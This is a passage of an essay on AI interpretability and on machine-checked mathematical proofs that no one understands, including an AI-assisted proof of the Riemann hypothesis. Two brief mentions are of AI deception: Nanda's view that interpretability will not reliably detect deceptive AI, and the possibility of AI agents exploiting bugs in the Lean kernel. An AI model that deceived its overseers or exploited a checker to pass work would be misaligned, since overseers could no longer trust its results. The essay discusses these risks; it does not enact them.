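But a system's complexity doesn't rule out understanding some of its parts. The human body is complex too, yet William Harvey worked out that the heart pumps blood in a circle. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology, where people understand many mechanisms without a theory of the whole animal. The way a model adds two numbers can be understood in the same way. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is stronger if the aim is to guarantee that a model contains nothing dangerous, because a guarantee has to cover the parts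 that nobody has examined.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team doing this kind of research, accepts much of the criticism and continues the work. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, also from May 2025, Nanda argued that no available method, whether based on a model's internals or only on its behaviour, is likely to be highly reliable. Interpretability is therefore worth having as one safeguard among several.

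A second safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose that reading a model's reasoning misses 30% of faults and that inspecting its features also misses 30%. If the failures are unrelated, the two checks together miss only 9%, but if both fail on the same difficult cases, the second check adds nothing. The addition case is mildly encouraging because the graph showed what the model's own account got wrong.

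An older argument explains why the difficulty arose. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton reviewed seventy years of research on chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, and those programs had lost to general methods that used more computation to search and learn. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

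Haiku's arithmetic is a small example. Every engineer at Anthropic knows how to carry the 1, but nobody wrote this into the model, and during training it learned a way of adding that suited the network better. Still, Sutton was advising people who build systems. It is unwise to design a mind from a list of its contents, but people may still be able to study those contents once the mind exists.

### Readable models and machine interpreters

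Some researchers try to avoid the problem by training networks that are easier to read, much as Rudin recommended for medicine. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small language models in which they had forced nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving each unit with only a few connections that a person can follow. For example, when a quotation in computer code opens with a single or double mark, the model has to close it with the same kind. The researchers could isolate the few parts that detect the opening mark, record its kind and copy this to the end.

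This explanation describes the model's own parts, so it doesn't rely on an imitation of the model that might be wrong. However, these models learned to match quotation marks, a much simpler task than competition mathematics. They also need far more computation than ordinary models to reach the same ability. Unless that requirement falls a great deal, developers who compete on ability have little reason to build their main products this way.

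The other hope is to have machines interpret a model's parts. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of each of the 307,200 units in GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller model. To grade each description, GPT-4 used it to predict when the unit would be active, and the researchers compared the prediction with the real activity. Only about a thousand descriptions scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect. Two years later, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels that a program had written but generally found human labels more reliable. Models have improved enormously since then, and automation makes it more practical to label 30 million features.

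Ameisen and colleagues remark in passing that in future it may be enough for features to be "AI-interpretable". That could be true for safety, if the aim is only to find and remove faults, but it would not give people the understanding that Amodei asked for. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, long one of the best-known critics of language models, also regrets the lack of that understanding. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the new system impressive but is disappointed to know so little about how it works. He says that this makes him less confident about what it can and can't do, but he does not take it as evidence that the system lacks ability.

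Lindsey and colleagues describe AI as a new kind of intelligence, partly like ours and partly "entirely alien". They could explain the responses of the systems they studied to their own satisfaction about a quarter of the time.

A machine interpreter would raise the same problem as the model's account of its sum. Its report would be another fluent explanation from a language model, and it might describe the method people expect instead of the one the model used. People could test the report by using it to predict what the model will answer after they replace "6 + 9" with "1 + 2", then making the change and checking whether the model answers 93.

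## Mathematical proofs that are checked but not understood

A reader can agree with every step of a mathematical proof and still not see why the theorem is true. Computers can also check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians have argued about such proofs since 1976.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Alfred Kempe had published a short proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

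Appel and Haken kept Kempe's strategy. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. Count the sea as a country, and assume that exactly three countries meet at each corner. A formula of Leonhard Euler's then implies that

Σ (6 − *k*) = 12,

where the sum runs over all the countries and *k* is the number of neighbours each one has. If every country had six or more neighbours, the total could not be positive, so at least one country has five or fewer.

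Suppose the smallest map that needs five colours has a country with three neighbours. Merging that country with one of its neighbours makes a smaller map, which can be coloured with four colours. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, so there is one left for it and the original map doesn't need five. Kempe also handled countries with four neighbours, by swapping two colours in part of the map, but he made a mistake in the case of five neighbours.

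Appel and Haken replaced that case with nearly two thousand larger groups of countries. They showed, largely by hand, that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these groups. A computer then showed that such a map could not contain any of them, because a four-colouring of a smaller map could always be turned into a four-colouring of the whole map. Some groups were surrounded by a ring of fourteen countries, and there are 199,291 ways to colour such a ring, even if you ignore which colour is which. The checking took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

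A student can learn this strategy in an afternoon, but nobody could read the computer's part of the proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that anyone who accepts the proof has changed what "proof" means. Mathematicians can see for themselves that a traditional proof is right, but here they have to trust that a machine did what its programmers intended, which is closer to trusting an experiment. Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who proves many theorems in the usual way and then starts to justify new ones by saying "Simon says". The other Martians believe him and build on his results. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

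Thomas Tymoczko was right that readers of the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem have to trust a computation they cannot check by hand. But mathematicians could check Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the same theorem by hand, and it still took eleven years for anyone to find the error in it.

The mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy was mostly about understanding and had little to do with trust. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that few people doubted the four-colour theorem but many wanted to understand why it was true. He thought the aim of mathematics was human understanding, and that theorems were one means to it. In the 1970s he had proved one result after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon began to leave the subject. He concluded that he had mostly given them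 theorems when they wanted new ways of thinking. Thurston understood his own proofs very well, so a field can suffer from a lack of shared understanding even when no machine is involved.

Later work made the proof easier to trust. By 1996 Neil Robertson and three colleagues had reduced the list to 633 groups. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a program called Coq checked down to the rules of logic, including the part that Appel and Haken had left to their computer. That left little reason to worry about a programming error, but the theorem was no easier to understand.

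### What a proof checker guarantees

Coq is a proof checker. The one most mathematicians now use is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Here is a theorem in two lines of Lean:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line states that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for any two natural numbers. The second line is the proof, which only cites a theorem from Lean's library. Lean checks that the cited theorem, applied to *a* and *b*, gives exactly the statement in the first line. If the author had cited `Nat.mul_comm`, the matching theorem about multiplication, Lean would have reported an error. The library theorem has its own proof, which rests on other theorems, and so on down to the axioms.

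A small program called the kernel makes the final check. Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers in 2026. He knows of no AI agent that tried to exploit such a bug without being asked. As a precaution, users can run the same proof through several checkers written by different programmers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

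A person who trusts the checkers does not have to read the second line of the example, but she still has to read the first and know what its terms mean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how a reader can misunderstand such a statement in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. He writes a statement in Lean that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>.

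That mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose someone adds the missing condition but types "*a* < 0" instead of "*a* > 0". No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem no longer applies to any number, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

Some statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom's AI proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition of one group would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. But a successful proof would not reveal an error that made the theorem too easy.

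Readers also have to check that the Lean code matches the written paper. OpenAI published hundreds of AI-generated results in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a related problem with a result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which OpenAI announced in September. Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues found that the Lean proof did not follow the written one. Readers of the paper would have learned an argument that Lean had not checked, much as Haiku's user learned a method of addition that Haiku had not used.

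### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number *x* above 1 had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, we could predict how many primes there are up to *n*. Under the hypothesis, the actual number never differs from this prediction by much more than √*n*. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million and the prediction is about 78,627, a difference of about 129, while √*n* is 1,000.

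On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a more general version. He had worked on it with Claude for months. He supplied some of the main ideas and steered the early stages, but Claude outpaced him near the end and used theory he had not mastered. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines.

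People checked the proof in about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified on 21 November that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent checkers had accepted it, and two programs had confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis exactly as Mathlib states it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement sixteen months earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

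On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same general hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of AI models. Meanwhile, the proof Alpöge had announced was passing every test, though nobody could read it.

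Mathematicians began to explain Alpöge's proof almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that experts already understood:

1. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes, and shows that they stay below it throughout long stretches of numbers, however far out you go.
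2. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that the interesting zeros of a function, the zeta function, all lie on one line. If a zero lay to the right of the line, the sums would have to break the limit somewhere in those stretches.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so if there are none to the right of it, there are none to the left.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide written with the help of AI models from three companies. The version published on 21 November had 164 pages, and the next day's had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate but reduces the estimate to thirteen further hypotheses that it does not prove. On 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. An edition meant for readers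 has 300,000 lines. Most of the original length therefore came from how Claude and Alpöge had written the proof, not from the theorem.

On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day a short derivation by Holtz (2026) appeared in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. Holtz also leaves out the hardest part, and states in the summary that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound. After twelve days, experts could explain why the estimate is enough, but their accounts still relied on Lean for the estimate itself. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

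### Proofs that people understood sooner

Experts understood some of the other proofs of 2026 much faster. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that they meet every condition in a list. A typical condition is "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible settings. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some fixed *δ* above zero, every method needs at least about 2<sup>*δn*</sup> steps in the worst case.

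OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, with a proof in Lean. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People who can simplify a proof usually understand it, unless they used AI to simplify it. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and said that a Claude model had found the central method without human input.

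The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials that take yes-or-no variables and always have a value between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies noticeably between inputs, at least one variable has a noticeable effect on it. These polynomials describe how likely a quantum computer is to answer yes after reading a small part of its data. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can read the most influential variable, then the next, and soon predict the answer for most inputs. A quantum computer therefore could not usually answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

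The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November. Its research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Later that month, Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

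Those experts know the proof but not how the model found it. Turing predicted work of this kind in 1951.

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems, such as dividing a network in two to cut as many links as possible, even good approximate answers are hard to find. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs in the release. He quoted his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without help from AI and called its central construction "some alien craziness". But by that first evening she had identified the new construction and noticed that the paper proves the main applications separately. She had also asked an OpenAI model for a clear statement of one step, and it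 pieced one together from claims scattered through the paper, so at least some of her difficulty came from bad exposition.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Tao (2026) ranked three results announced on 20 November, all produced with heavy use of AI, by how "digested" they were. The most digested result, that an ideal fluid without friction can develop an infinite value in a finite time, had a proof that people could read. The paper on the same question for fluids with friction needed more work, but its strategy was clear because it followed a route that experts had expected. The Riemann proof was the least digested. In September, Tao (2026) had described an earlier AI-assisted proof about fluids. One of its authors, Tristan Buckmaster, had explained its key ideas to him over the phone. An author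 who can explain a proof's key ideas probably understands it, however much of it a machine wrote.

### More results than people can read

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 of the top hundred in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous annual record was four. Among the top three hundred, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which people can often understand by looking at them, whereas a long proof may take months to read.

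New results also interrupt the reading of old ones. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP and VNP differ. This means roughly that computing the permanent, a formula for a square table of numbers, takes vastly more additions and multiplications than computing the similar-looking determinant. Since the late 1970s, researchers had regarded the question as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computing.

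Institutions have started to ask for evidence that authors understand their own work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. It also makes submissions public and limits each person to five. Authors may use AI, but the organisers say in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as usual.

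A video is a weak test, because an author can read out an explanation that a model wrote. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), Fortnow describes a stronger test that a group of theory faculty has suggested for hiring. Committees would consider any work from before July 2026 and at most three later works, and test how well the candidate understands them. An interviewer can ask what happens if one assumption is weakened, and a candidate who has only memorised a script will struggle to answer.

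The people who build Lean's libraries have a different worry, about a project that aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the general aim but warn that a hasty effort would probably do lasting damage.

### Is verification enough?

Hales, who led the effort to formalise a proof about the densest way to stack spheres, values mathematics most for its consistency and reliability. For someone who shares this view, verifying a proof matters more than understanding it. Understanding is welcome, but mathematicians can accept the theorem without it.

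A programmer can rely on the Riemann proof without understanding it. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a way to decide whether a number *n* is prime by testing it against a series of smaller numbers. Eric Bach later showed that if the general Riemann hypothesis is true, the series can stop at 2(ln *n*)<sup>2</sup>. For a number of a hundred digits, that is at most about 106,000 tests. Since 20 November Bach's result has no longer depended on an unproved hypothesis. The practical gain is small, because other reliable tests exist, but many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those whose assumption Alpöge proved became more valuable that day. A player who only wants to know whether a position is won can likewise use an endgame database without understanding it.

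The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, take the other side. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use. In the past, logical proofs were nearly always intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormous one without first having the ideas. Now a machine can produce one without anybody having them. De Toffoli and Duede think that such a proof answers a problem without solving it. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they add that a mathematician can in principle check an ordinary proof without relying on anyone else.

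Tao (2026) gave a more specific reason for concern in September, before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. He wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem matters little for weather forecasts or other applications, since engineers already know how well their methods work. He thought its value lay mainly in the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it, and he feared that an answer generated mostly by AI could spoil it as a source of further progress. Thurston had seen something similar happen in the study of foliations.

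De Toffoli and Duede are partly arguing about words, because they count a problem as solved only if the solution is intelligible. Their claim about value holds better for some problems than others. If a problem matters mostly for the ideas it prompts, as Tao thinks Navier–Stokes does, an unexplained answer gives mathematicians little and may discourage them from looking for more. The Riemann hypothesis has consequences that people want for their own sake. But Aaronson points out that AI had already proved a weaker version in October with most of the same implications for number theory, so ideas make up a larger share of what the full proof would add.

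But an unexplained proof can still be a source of ideas. Mathematicians who study one know that the argument works, so they will not spend years on a gap that nobody can fill. They can also delete a step and see whether Lean still accepts the rest. Checking has helped people understand proofs before. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to validate and clarify a complicated proof of his. It would be fair to call the Riemann proof an "empty triumph" if people had stopped once they knew the answer, but in the first two weeks they kept working on it.

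### Beyond experts, or only new to them?

No proof from 2026 has yet turned out to be too hard for experts to understand. Researchers simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days and understood the Aaronson–Ambainis proof within weeks. The Riemann proof was only two weeks old in early December. Some human proofs have taken much longer to understand. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians did not finish publishing complete accounts of it until 2006.

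These examples may give too favourable a picture, because experts write about the proofs they understand. Nobody seems to have counted how many of OpenAI's October results at least one person can now explain, and that number would be better evidence than a few famous cases. The length of the Lean code is a poor measure of whether people understand a proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, nearly as many as Alpöge's proof, although mathematicians have understood a proof of Fermat's theorem since the 1990s.

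Some theorems have no proof short enough for people to read. If there were a rule for calculating, from any statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a computer could try every proof up to that limit and find out whether the statement has one. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this, so no such rule exists. For any limit you can calculate, such as a billion times the length of the statement, some theorems have only longer proofs. A machine might one day prove a theorem of this kind that people care about, but mathematicians could not easily tell that no shorter proof existed, and they would probably keep looking for one.

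The four-colour theorem is the closest we have to an example. Twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof, the best proof still required a computer to check 633 groups of countries. Yet mathematicians understand why those checks are enough and can explain the strategy to a student. If the estimate in the Riemann proof goes unexplained for as long, they may end up in the same position, understanding why the estimate matters but with only a computer check to show that it is true.
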